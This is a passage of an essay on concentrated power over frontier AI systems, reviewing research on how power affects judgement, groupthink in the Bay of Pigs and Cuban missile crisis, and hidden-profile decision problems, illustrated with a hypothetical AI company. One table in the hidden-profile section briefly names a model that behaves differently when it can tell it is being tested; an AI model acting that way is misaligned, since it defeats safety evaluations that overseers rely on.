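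OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, as Wheatley points out, although it published the weights of two others in 2025. Anthropic has published none. Nearly all the big Chinese AI companies publish theirs, so anyone with enough computers can run their models. Wheatley reported in August that these models had matched the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's best, which suggests that an American team's exclusive advantage may not last long. But even a short lead could matter a great deal if the team meant to use it.

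Wide access also arms attackers. Altman conceded part of this at a summit in February, when he warned that people could misuse open-source biology models to create pathogens and said that society would have to become more resilient, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*. Amodei thinks biological attacks may be much harder to manage than cyberattacks because the attacker has such an advantage. Stockpiles and disease surveillance take years to build, according to Anthropic's proposal, whereas an open model could reach a malicious user in an afternoon.

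Publishing weights also makes regulation harder. Khan observes that a developer can't monitor incidents once other people run the model on their own machines, and *Who Can Say No?* adds that a supervisor then has no company to work inside. Hassabis would test open models before release, like any others, but nobody could recall the weights if the tests missed something.

Konwinski's supporters can reply that access comes in degrees. A university laboratory can study a model through the company's servers, under its own name and with its queries recorded, without holding the weights. Thousands of researchers could find flaws this way while a would-be poisoner got no access. The reply would be stronger if someone other than the company chose the researchers, since otherwise the company would be choosing its own critics.

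Even full access is a limited check on a small team. If Larkfield published its model's weights, its executives would still have far more chips than almost anyone who downloaded the weights. They could run thousands of copies of the model where a university might run ten, and they could start training the next model the same day.

### What the disagreement turns on

This dispute is partly about values, such as how much liberty to give up for a given amount of safety, but much of it depends on facts about how people and institutions behave.

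The case for dividing or removing a small team's power depends partly on whether power changes the judgement of those who hold it. If careful people stay careful, choosing them well is the main safeguard, and requiring a second person's approval mainly prevents accidents. If power makes people surer of themselves and less interested in objections, choosing careful people offers less protection over time. Power would then affect regulators and heads of government too, which weakens the case for simply moving it to them.

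People also disagree about how well small groups decide. A chief executive and two trusted colleagues may decide better than a committee of forty because they know more and can speak frankly. They may also agree too soon and leave important facts unmentioned. If they do this because they are close, adding more insiders won't help much, and the case for bringing in outsiders is stronger.

Earlier secret weapons projects offer some evidence about the effects of tight control. Its supporters would expect the work to have gone well and secrecy to have kept dangerous knowledge from spreading. Critics would expect secrecy to have hidden errors, silenced doubters and perhaps failed to keep out spies.

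The case for dividing a small team's power also depends on how much the team still needs other people. If misusing a model requires the cooperation of hundreds of engineers, officials and suppliers, their ability to refuse is a check even without formal rules. Formal checks and wider access become much more urgent if AI systems can do those people's work.

The last question is whether each kind of check holds when someone powerful wants to get round it. Two-person rules, company boards, trusts, inspectors and whistleblowers all have records, which allow a fairer comparison than setting one's favourite safeguard at its best against the alternatives at their worst. A research commons with access to frontier systems has no record yet.

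## Does holding power change how people judge?

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how power affects people. They usually give some students a little power, or ask them to remember having it, and compare them with students who have none. Many experiments suggest that power makes people surer of themselves and less willing to listen. But some of the best-known experiments are small, some failed when other laboratories repeated them, and few gave anyone real power over another person.

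### The approach-inhibition theory

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published the approach-inhibition theory of power in 2003, and it has guided most of the research since. As Guinote explains in *How Power Affects People* (2017), powerful people control things that others want, such as money and jobs, so rewards come to them more easily and fewer people can obstruct or punish them. According to the theory, this stimulates the behavioural approach system, which moves people towards things they want. Someone in that state pays more attention to possible rewards, feels more cheerful, thinks faster and more automatically, and acts with less restraint. People without power face more threats and constraints, which stimulate a separate inhibition system. They look out for danger, feel worse, think more deliberately and hold back.

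A lack of restraint can do good as well as harm. It might lead one manager to shout at a subordinate and another to report a fault that everybody else was afraid to mention. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson also expected the effects of power to vary with a person's temperament and culture, how secure their position was, and whether they had to answer to anybody.

Suppose Larkfield's research head watches an unreleased model do something remarkable. If the theory is right, the research head will think of what the company could do with it sooner than of what could go wrong. A junior engineer looking at the same result would be more likely to notice the danger, but would also be more reluctant to mention it.

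Guinote keeps part of this theory but doubts that powerful people mainly seek pleasure or reward. In her view, power makes people pursue their existing goals with more energy and ignore whatever seems irrelevant to those goals. If she is right, power would make a founder whose main goal is safety work harder at it, even if the founder had a mistaken idea of what safety requires, and pay less attention to evidence that didn't seem relevant to that idea.

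### Experiments with remembered power

In many of these studies, nobody has any power during the experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants to write about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them, then give everyone an apparently unrelated task. A reliable difference between the two groups' results must therefore come from the writing, but it doesn't show that running a company for ten years would have the same effect.

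Adam Galinsky and colleagues used this method in a 2006 paper, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. In its best-known experiment, 57 students each drew a capital E on their own forehead. They could draw it to read correctly either from their own point of view or to someone facing them. A third of those who had recalled having power drew it from their own point of view, compared with 12% of those who had recalled lacking it. Galinsky and his colleagues concluded that power makes people less likely to take another person's perspective.

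Nathanael Fast and colleagues tested whether power gives people a false sense of control. In a small experiment they published in 2009, participants could win money by predicting the roll of a die, and chose whether to roll it themselves or let the experimenter do it. The choice made no difference to the odds. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll, compared with fewer than 70% of the others. But some of them may just have wanted to roll the die, since doing so didn't hurt their chances.

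Advice matters more to the running of a company. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, measured how far people moved from their first guess towards somebody else's:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (adviser's guess − first guess)

Someone who first guesses $30,000, hears an adviser guess $40,000 and settles on $32,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. A weight of 0.5 would average the two guesses, which is often a good policy when neither person is known to be the better judge.

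In one of the paper's experiments, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars, wrote for two minutes, and then saw another person's estimates as advice. Those who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about their recent meals. The first group was also more confident in its initial estimates, which were no more accurate than those of the other groups. The advice was always correct to the nearest dollar, so ignoring it was bound to make estimates less accurate.

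In a further experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees, with real guesses by earlier participants as advice. Again, those who had recalled having power gave the advice less weight (0.19 against 0.25). Their final guesses were wrong by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the others. The paper's abstract reports this as a loss of accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). A gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time if power made no difference.

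See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, most of them still in full-time jobs. Respondents rated their own power at work, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. Those who reported more power were rated slightly less willing to take advice. The relationship was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for other factors, including whether coworkers thought the person was a good leader. Still, the survey is useful because it concerns power that people had actually held for some time.

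Even participants who recalled being powerless gave advice only about half the weight they would have given it by averaging it with their own first guess. Power therefore did not cause most of the neglect of advice in these experiments. A company that only removed its most powerful executives would still have people who trusted their own first guesses too much.

### Power over other people's pay

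In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues objected that remembering power isn't the same as having it, and that participants asked to remember it may guess what the researchers hope to see. They instead let some students decide what others would earn, and chose these leaders by lot to rule out the possibility that selfish people had sought the job.

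In the first experiment, 162 leaders, each with one or three followers, made a single decision. They could accept a standard division of the money, give up 10 points so that the followers gained 20, or take an extra 50 points while the followers lost 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and took 180 from the followers.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
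| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The percentages are the estimated chances that a leader would take extra money at the group's expense. They were twice as high for the leaders with the most power as for those with the least, even though the followers were in the same room.

A second experiment, with 168 leaders, ran over fifteen rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, all the students said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers announced this result to everyone. Some leaders later received two more followers, and then the very profitable fourth option. Among those who had originally rejected the selfish choice, 81% of the leaders with extra power made it at least once in the later rounds, compared with 53% of the leaders whose power never grew.

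This is the most useful of the four studies for understanding AI companies, because the power was real and the leaders broke a rule they had just endorsed. However, its results are seriously ambiguous. The researchers kept the ratio between the leader's gain and the followers' total loss the same throughout, so with three followers each person lost only 20 points instead of 60. The fourth option also offered three times the prize. People may simply have found 150 points harder to refuse than 50, without power changing anyone's judgement.

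The timing somewhat supports this second reading. When leaders in the second experiment received more followers, the estimated probability that they would act selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25%, which could easily be chance. It rose to 39% when the bigger prize became available. Executives who gain control of a more capable model also gain more profitable ways to misuse it, so which explanation is right may matter little to a company except when it chooses a remedy. Removing the most tempting options from any one person's reach would shrink the prize, while training executives to consider other people would not.

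### Repeating the experiments

The forehead experiment has not replicated well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt by Many Labs 3, a large collaboration, which found no evidence in 2016 that power affects perspective-taking. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and with online participants in the United States and Britain. Only the American online group's results leaned in the predicted direction.

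Their overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean power had no effect. Galinsky's original percentages imply a ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 with the comparison reversed, and both are well outside the interval. A small effect could still exist, but one as large as the original is very unlikely. The 2006 paper also included other tasks, such as reading emotions from faces, and the failure to replicate the forehead result doesn't establish whether those results hold.

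Other work raises doubts about the writing exercise. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies, meaning the researchers registered their plans before collecting data so they couldn't choose a flattering analysis afterwards. In two of the studies, standard ways of prompting people to feel powerful failed to change how powerful they felt. *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* retested a claim that remembering having power greatly improves people's performance at golf and darts, and found little or no effect.

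See and colleagues checked that their exercise had worked, and the two groups gave very different answers. But they asked people how the remembered situation had made them feel, not how powerful they felt while guessing the value of the coins. People can accurately remember having been in charge without feeling powerful now.

Lammers et al. defend the exercise. They found that its effect depends on how easily people can recall a suitable memory, and suggest that some replications failed because their participants found this harder. The explanation is reasonable, and researchers can test it by measuring ease of recall. Without that measurement, they could use the explanation to excuse almost any failed replication. The method remains popular, and *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, a 2026 paper, relies on it.

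Weak results in this field can spread widely, as power posing did. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported, from an experiment with 42 participants, that holding an expansive posture for two minutes changed people's hormone levels and made them feel more powerful and more willing to gamble. Cuddy's lecture became one of the most popular TED talks, and many people took up the poses before job interviews. *Embodying Power*, a preregistered replication with 305 participants, found that posture didn't change their choices. In 2016 Carney said publicly that she no longer believed in the effect.

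*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University, combined 1,712 results from studies with 269,534 participants and concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. Power was more strongly associated with bold, reward-seeking behaviour than powerlessness was with caution, and feelings accounted for more of the link between power and behaviour than thoughts did. These are average associations, and some may arise partly because cheerful, assertive people probably win more promotions. Any faults in the original studies also affect the combined results.

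Wei and Jiao's *权力接近−抑制行为理论* (2025), a Chinese meta-analysis of 154 papers, separated people's actual positions from their feeling of power and found that the feeling explained behaviour better. A high position made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more restrained. This makes it harder to extend results from the writing exercises to executives, because the exercises produce at most the feeling of power and may leave out whatever in a real job holds people back.

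The effect on generosity is harder to find. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others. Power may have no effect on generosity, or it may make some people more generous and others less, leaving the average near zero.

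### Does power corrupt people or reveal them?

Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh argued in 2001 that the effect of power depends on who holds it. They distinguished people who feel responsible for others' needs from people who expect a return for whatever they give. In one experiment, students sat in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair and divided tasks between themselves and another participant. In the professor's chair, students who felt responsible for others took on more of the work, and those who expected a return took on less.

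Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found something similar in 2012 with moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. Students wrote about power and then took points from a shared pool, knowing that if everyone took too many, they would all lose. Among those who had recalled having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 of a possible ten points, and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

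In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine and says it magnifies what is already in a person. He advises companies to choose the right people before giving them power, or to train them. This is close to the view that a frontier AI system is safest with a few well-chosen people. Sturm and Antonakis note in *Interpersonal Power* (2013) that power usually gives people a sense of entitlement but doesn't always have bad consequences.

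Bendahan's experiments are the main evidence against relying on leaders' honesty. Students who scored as more honest on a personality questionnaire behaved better at the start, but as their power grew, their conduct worsened about as much as other people's. Power had a stronger effect on students with high testosterone, which suggests that individuals differ, though a single sample of Swiss business students is weak evidence for that. Companies are also unlikely to test candidates' testosterone when choosing a chief executive.

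The two claims are compatible, so I don't expect either side to win this argument outright. People differ, and power lets them act on those differences more freely, but it may also push most of them somewhat in the same direction.

Choosing leaders well is also difficult in practice. Nearly all of Bendahan's students said beforehand that a responsible leader wouldn't take the selfish option, and they probably meant it. An AI company would likewise learn little by asking candidates for its top jobs how they would use the weights. Their conduct in earlier positions of power would be better evidence, but few people have held a comparable position.

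Good character protects less against overconfidence than against greed. See's participants had no selfish reason to ignore advice about coins in a jar, and ignoring it made their answers worse. A chief executive who wants to prevent a disaster could discount a safety researcher's warning in the same way.

### Chief executives and heads of government

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for overconfidence among chief executives of large American companies. They studied those who kept their stock options long after a prudent person would have cashed them in. Most of these executives' wealth already depended on the company, so holding on suggested unusual faith in its future under their leadership. Their odds of buying another company were 65% higher than those of other chief executives. Investors also reacted worse to their deals, with the buyer's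 share price falling by about 0.9% on the announcement, compared with 0.12% for the rest.

This evidence comes from real decisions with a great deal of money at stake, which no laboratory can offer. But it shows only that overconfident people run companies, not that running a company made them overconfident, since boards may prefer confident candidates. Overconfidence also isn't always bad for shareholders. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh found in 2012 that firms with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents for the money they spent on research.

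Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira studied power more directly in 2005. They compared companies whose chief executive made the important decisions with companies where other executives had more say. The first group's returns varied more, and it included more of the best performers and more of the worst. An investor who owns shares in a hundred companies can accept that variation, but the public can't spread its risk in the same way if one bad decision about a frontier system could harm everybody.

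David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained in neurology, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a "hubris syndrome" that leaders acquire in office and usually lose after leaving it. Their 2009 article in the journal *Brain* lists fourteen signs, including contempt for advice, recklessness, and a belief that only history or God can judge the leader. They reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and judged that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had developed it.

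The description is weak evidence that power changes how people judge. Owen and Davidson diagnosed their subjects from biographies and public records, already knowing which decisions had turned out badly. Owen had also been a political opponent of some of them. Half of the signs overlap with narcissistic personality disorder, so these leaders may have been much the same before they took office. A fairer test would have independent judges rate leaders' speeches and letters from before and after they gained power, without knowing who wrote them or when.

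### How much of this applies to AI executives

Power could affect the executives of AI companies more than it affected the students in these experiments. The executives hold power for years, while the students spent minutes recalling it, and the executives also have wealth, admirers and staff who depend on them. But their professional advisers and public reputations could reduce the effect, and Wei and Jiao's finding suggests that a high position may itself make people more restrained.

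A student who misjudges a jar of coins can learn the right answer at once, but a chief executive who wrongly decides that a model has no dangerous abilities may hear nothing for months and take the silence as proof of good judgement. OpenAI's staff have repeatedly misjudged what their models could do, and those errors became known only because the models produced theorems that other people could read.

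For these reasons, nobody can apply a laboratory figure, such as a weight of 0.19 on advice, to the head of an AI company. The experiments justify a modest expectation that power will make a person bolder and somewhat less open to correction, but not a prediction that most leaders will become corrupt. A company that plans for this effect will want its leaders to have to explain themselves to somebody, and research on accountability gives some guidance on how to arrange that.

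### When answering to others helps

In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that having to justify a decision sometimes improves judgement, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes it worse. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people reached the decision than in how it turned out.

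People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already committed to a decision put their effort into defending it. Those who expect to be judged only by results may keep funding a failing project, because stopping would mean admitting failure. Even the right sort of accountability can do harm when it makes people so anxious to consider everything that they give weight to irrelevant facts.

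Larkfield's arrangements fall short of these standards. The board hears about a model when it is nearly finished and the chief executive has already promised it to customers. The directors know less about the model than the person presenting it, and the chief executive knows which directors are keen to sell. Presenting to the board under those conditions would mostly give the chief executive practice in defending the launch.

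The company could do better without changing anyone's formal powers. Before the final safety tests, the board could ask the chief executive to write down which results would justify a delay. A technically competent director who had given no hint of a preference could then go through the reasoning with the chief executive and the people who ran the tests. Working out the cost of a delay in advance, as Sharma suggests, would also help, because both steps make executives consider stopping while they can still change their minds.

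Shareholders are a poorer audience for this purpose because their main wish is obvious and they usually judge a decision by its results. A regulator that publishes an exact list of tests may have a similar problem, because companies can learn to pass them without thinking about dangers the tests don't cover.

Much of the research behind Lerner and Tetlock's review also used students and brief tasks, so it shares some of the limits of the research on power. But the conditions the review describes are easy to try, and a company would lose little if they helped less than expected. They depend on an audience willing to ask hard questions, which is less likely if a powerful leader has taught the people in the room to keep quiet.

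## Do small, closed groups decide badly?

People may also keep quiet because they like their colleagues and don't want to spoil an agreement. In *Groupthink*, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis blamed this habit for several of the worst decisions in American foreign policy. He used "groupthink" to mean a close group's tendency to put agreement ahead of examining alternatives. Janis studied governments but thought it could happen in business too. The leaders of an AI company may be prone to it, since they often share a mission and secrecy limits whom they can consult.

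### Janis's model and his two Cuban cases

Janis originally named four conditions that make groupthink likely: the members are close, they hear little from outsiders, their leader promotes a favoured answer, and they have no orderly way of comparing options. He thought closeness mattered most. He later added three more: members who think alike, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem (Esser, 1998, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*).

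Janis's best-known example is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President John F. Kennedy had approved the plan after discussing it with a very able group of advisers. Janis illustrated his eight symptoms of groupthink mainly with their meetings, and partly with President Lyndon Johnson's decisions on Vietnam.

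| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Feeling invulnerable | Kennedy's advisers thought they could hide the American role in the invasion, even after news of the plan leaked |
| Explaining away warnings | Johnson's officials expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to peace talks; if it didn't, they said, four more weeks would |
| Taking the group's morality for granted | Senator William Fulbright told the group about his misgivings, and Kennedy moved on without asking for reactions |
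| Stereotyping the enemy | Kennedy's advisers thought obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in one surprise attack |
| Putting pressure on doubters | Johnson greeted one sceptical aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, opposed the invasion in a memorandum but asked only a few timid questions in meetings |
| Assuming everyone agrees | Kennedy and his two senior cabinet members had quite different ideas of the invasion plan |
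| Shielding the leader | Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told Schlesinger to stop objecting because the president had decided |

According to Janis, a group in this state considers only a few options, often two. It doesn't reconsider its first choice when new risks appear, and it doesn't look for ways to improve the options it rejected. It makes little use of experts, prefers facts that support its plan, and doesn't prepare for setbacks.

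Janis contrasted the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began when American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy consulted much the same people, now called the Executive Committee, or ExComm. This time he encouraged them to challenge one another, brought in outside experts, had them work in smaller groups and stayed away from some meetings. On 28 October, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

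If Janis was right about this contrast, a company's leaders might be able to avoid disaster by changing how they run their meetings, without adding outsiders or taking power from anyone.

### What the files and tapes add

Later evidence weakens this account of the Bay of Pigs. The CIA's inspector general found that the plan relied on a popular uprising for which the agency had no evidence. According to the National Security Archive (2026), which obtained his report, he also found that CIA officials had misled the White House into thinking success was still likely. Better meetings could not have supplied facts that the CIA was withholding. Janis acknowledged the faulty intelligence but pointed out that none of Kennedy's advisers had questioned the planners about it.

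Gleijeses (1995) studied newly declassified documents on the Bay of Pigs, interviewed participants, and concluded that the CIA and the White House had each wrongly assumed that the other meant the same thing. This resembles Janis's illusion of agreement, but it arose between two organisations, not within a close group. Roderick Kramer reassessed the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam in 1998 and concluded that Janis had exaggerated the role of group feeling, and that Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by how much political damage they might suffer. An adviser who expects the president to reject an argument for political reasons may stay silent even with no wish to preserve harmony.

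Janis wrote about the missile crisis before the public could hear President Kennedy's secret recordings of the ExComm, when Robert Kennedy's memoir was the main inside account. The historian Sheldon Stern, who heard the tapes while working at the Kennedy Library, lists the memoir's errors in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*. For example, Robert Kennedy presented himself as an early supporter of a naval blockade, but on the tapes he kept pressing for an invasion.

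On 27 October Khrushchev publicly offered to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. President Kennedy thought most people would find the trade fair, and he didn't want to start a war over missiles with little military value. Nearly all his advisers disagreed. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, Stern describes them arguing with Kennedy for hours and proposing replies that avoided the offer. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy that everyone in the government who dealt with the allies opposed a trade.

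The advisers spoke freely, which supports Janis's view of that group. But their open debate led them towards an answer that Kennedy considered dangerous, and he got the outcome he wanted by leaving most of them out of the decision. After the afternoon meeting, he invited eight people to the Oval Office. They quickly agreed that Robert Kennedy would privately assure the Soviet ambassador that the US would remove the Jupiter missiles once the crisis was over, provided the Soviets never mentioned the assurance.

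*The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) reports that some important ExComm members, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, never learned of the meeting with the ambassador. Kennedy also prepared a fallback plan in which the United Nations would propose the trade publicly. Only he, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and one intermediary knew of this plan.

In the Cuban Missile Crisis, a smaller, more secretive group reached a better decision than the larger one. Several of its members later defended keeping the missile trade secret in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, arguing that a public trade would have looked like a frightened concession at an ally's expense. But the smaller group helped because Kennedy wanted a compromise, and a president who wanted to invade could have left out the doubters just as easily.

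The secrecy also kept other officials from learning what had worked. Khrushchev tried to confirm the bargain in a letter, but Robert Kennedy returned the letter to avoid leaving a written record, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. The Pentagon, unaware of the bargain, then studied the crisis and concluded that American power had forced the Soviets to back down, according to the Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022). An AI company could make the same mistake if its leaders settled a dangerous incident privately and let the safety staff believe that the official procedure had worked.

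### Friendship matters less than the leader

Janis worked from historical cases and apparently considered experiments rather artificial, according to an article in The Psychologist. Other researchers ran experiments, usually by giving small groups of students a problem and varying one or two of the conditions he thought caused groupthink. Esser reviewed eleven of these studies and found little support for the idea that closeness causes groupthink. In three of them, members of close groups censored themselves less than members of looser ones, perhaps because they felt safer disagreeing with people they knew.

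The results for leaders fit the theory better. Four studies found that groups with a directive or power-seeking leader shared fewer facts or considered fewer solutions, and a fifth had mixed results. In one of the four, by Carrie Leana, groups tended to accept a solution that a directive leader had announced early, but their members privately agreed with it less. A chief executive could easily mistake this acceptance for real support.

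Esser also describes a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues of ten government decisions, including the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis. Faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted that its members would seek agreement, while their closeness predicted it only weakly. The researchers relied on historians' accounts, so they may partly have measured what historians already believed. But the experiments, in which researchers can assign leaders and procedures themselves, led to much the same conclusion.

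In three studies published in 2013, Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick tested how a leader's sense of power affects a team. They asked some team leaders to recall a time when they had power, then gave the teams a problem to work on. Those leaders talked more, their teammates communicated less openly, and the teams did worse. This happened only when the leader held a formal position, presumably because people let an official leader dominate but not an equal. Reminding leaders that every member had something to contribute largely removed the effect.

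The team studies used the same kind of writing exercise that failed to make people feel powerful in some other experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The explanation is still plausible, because a leader who talks for half of an hour-long meeting leaves five other people six minutes each.

### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also choose badly when everyone is honest and the leader says very little. A hidden profile is a decision problem whose best answer members can find only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Suppose Larkfield's three executives must decide whether to release a model on Friday or delay it. They agree to count each safety fact as two points and each commercial fact or routine test as one.

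| Fact | Who knows it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Customers are waiting for the model | All three | 1 for release |
| A rival will launch a similar model next week | All three | 1 for release |
| The model passed the standard tests | All three | 1 for release |
| The model behaves differently when it can tell that it is in a test | Research head | 2 for delay |
| The new servers have a flaw that a thief could use | Security head | 2 for delay |
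| The outside tester finished only half the work | Chief executive | 2 for delay |

Each executive knows of three points for release and two for delay, so all three start out favouring release. If they vote immediately, they choose release unanimously. If they share everything they know first, they find six points for delay and only three for release.

Sharing one fact doesn't fully solve the problem. If only the research head shares one, the other two executives know of four points for delay and change their minds, but the research head has learned nothing new and still favours release.

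In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked four-person groups of students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom had more good qualities than the others. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In one version, the researchers divided that candidate's good qualities among the members, so that each saw only a few, and 24% of the groups chose the best candidate. About a quarter of those groups' members had preferred that candidate before the discussion, so talking had hardly helped.

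Simple probability accounts for part of this. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. The chance that a fact known to *n* people comes up is

1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

A fact that all three Larkfield executives know has a 78% chance of coming up, compared with 40% for a private fact, which only one of them knows. The chance that all three private facts come up is about 6%. Inviting three more people and giving them the standard briefing wouldn't solve this. It would raise the chance that any given fact in the briefing comes up to 95%, but the chance for any one private fact would stay at 40%, or fall if people had less time to speak.

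People tend to trust information more when others confirm it, but nobody else can confirm a fact that only one person knows. They also judge a new fact by whether it fits the choice they already prefer. As a result, some groups choose wrongly even after hearing everything they need.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had, by about two standard deviations. Groups whose members each held only part of the information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all of it. Groups that mentioned more of the information held by only one member made better decisions. Whether groups talked in person or by computer made no clear difference.

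These experiments show what happens when a hidden profile exists, but not how often real decisions have one, because the researchers arranged the facts to mislead each group member. In most ordinary decisions, the facts that everyone knows probably favor the right choice. Secrecy makes hidden profiles more likely because it leaves different people knowing different facts. An AI company that lets only a few staff see security reports, and a different few see unreleased test results, may have good reasons for both rules, but it then depends on its leaders to bring those facts together.

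### Why agreement can turn into certainty

After discussion, a group often holds a more extreme version of the view most members started with. Psychologists call this group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss three political questions in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members' private answers also moved closer together within each group, so they weren't just agreeing out of politeness.

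People in such a group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. They may also want to seem at least as committed as everybody else. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) suggests that a "runaway norm" of this kind contributed to both the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Watergate scandal under President Richard Nixon. The same pressure could make a team reckless or too cautious, depending on whether it prides itself on boldness or caution.

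A group can be right to grow more confident as its members talk. Suppose three executives each start with even odds that a model is safe, and each then sees the result of a different, independent test that triples those odds. Each now puts the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%. If they combine their evidence, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if all three have read the same test report, the odds should stay at 3 to 1 however long they talk. Before treating agreement as reassurance, a board should ask how many separate pieces of evidence the agreement rests on.

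### What small groups do well

A small group can meet quickly, and its members are more likely to know what the others know and how far to trust them. Janis himself mentioned research showing that people who feel accepted by a group are less likely to conform out of fear. Amy Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that teams whose members felt safe admitting mistakes and asking for help learned more and performed better. Edmondson surveyed existing teams, so success may have made them feel safer, but the finding fits the experiments in which close groups censored themselves less.

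Privacy can help people speak frankly. Kennedy's advisers contradicted him repeatedly on 27 October, when only he and perhaps his brother knew they were being recorded. They might have said less in front of reporters or Congress. Similarly, an engineer who suspects that a model is dangerous may tell four trusted colleagues long before feeling ready to tell a regulator.

Leaving a decision to one person is worse than leaving it to a group, unless the company can identify its best judge. Gayle Hill's 1982 review of half a century of research found that groups generally did better than their average member but often worse than their best one. A small group has the greatest advantage when its members know different things and share what they know.

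Large committees can also decide badly, because many members may say nothing or assume that somebody else has checked the figures. The evidence gives more reason to worry about small groups that rarely hear from outsiders and defer to their leader than about small groups in general. Secrecy makes a group less likely to hear from outsiders, and its members are more likely to defer to a founder who has great authority.

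### Remedies that a company could try

Holding back the leader's opinion takes almost no effort and has fairly good support from experiments on directive leadership. It works only if the others don't already know what the leader wants. If Larkfield's chief executive has promised customers a launch on Friday, speaking last at Wednesday's meeting won't hide that preference. The chief executive would have to stay neutral before making the promise, or let someone else run the meeting.

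The evidence is better for asking people to write down their judgements before they talk. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Most of these studies concerned forecasts or numerical estimates, so the findings apply better to estimating the chance of a cyberattack than to deciding whether the company should accept that risk.

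But written verdicts alone would have failed at Larkfield, because all three executives would have written "release". They would also have needed to write down the facts behind their verdicts, especially any the others might not have. Stasser and colleagues found in 1995 that groups discussed more of their private information when everyone knew who was the expert on what. The person running the meeting could therefore ask the security head about security, and wait for the answer before inviting general discussion.

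Janis also recommended giving the same question to a second group under a different leader. He admitted that this would increase the risk of leaks, and there is little direct experimental evidence that it works. A second group can have its own bias. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess its estimates of Soviet strength. Most of the panel's members already thought the CIA was too relaxed, and many of their alarming estimates later proved too high. A company's second group would need its own access to the raw test results and should include people who don't all start from the same view. Otherwise a single cause, such as a faulty report, could defeat both groups at once, which is known as a common-mode failure.

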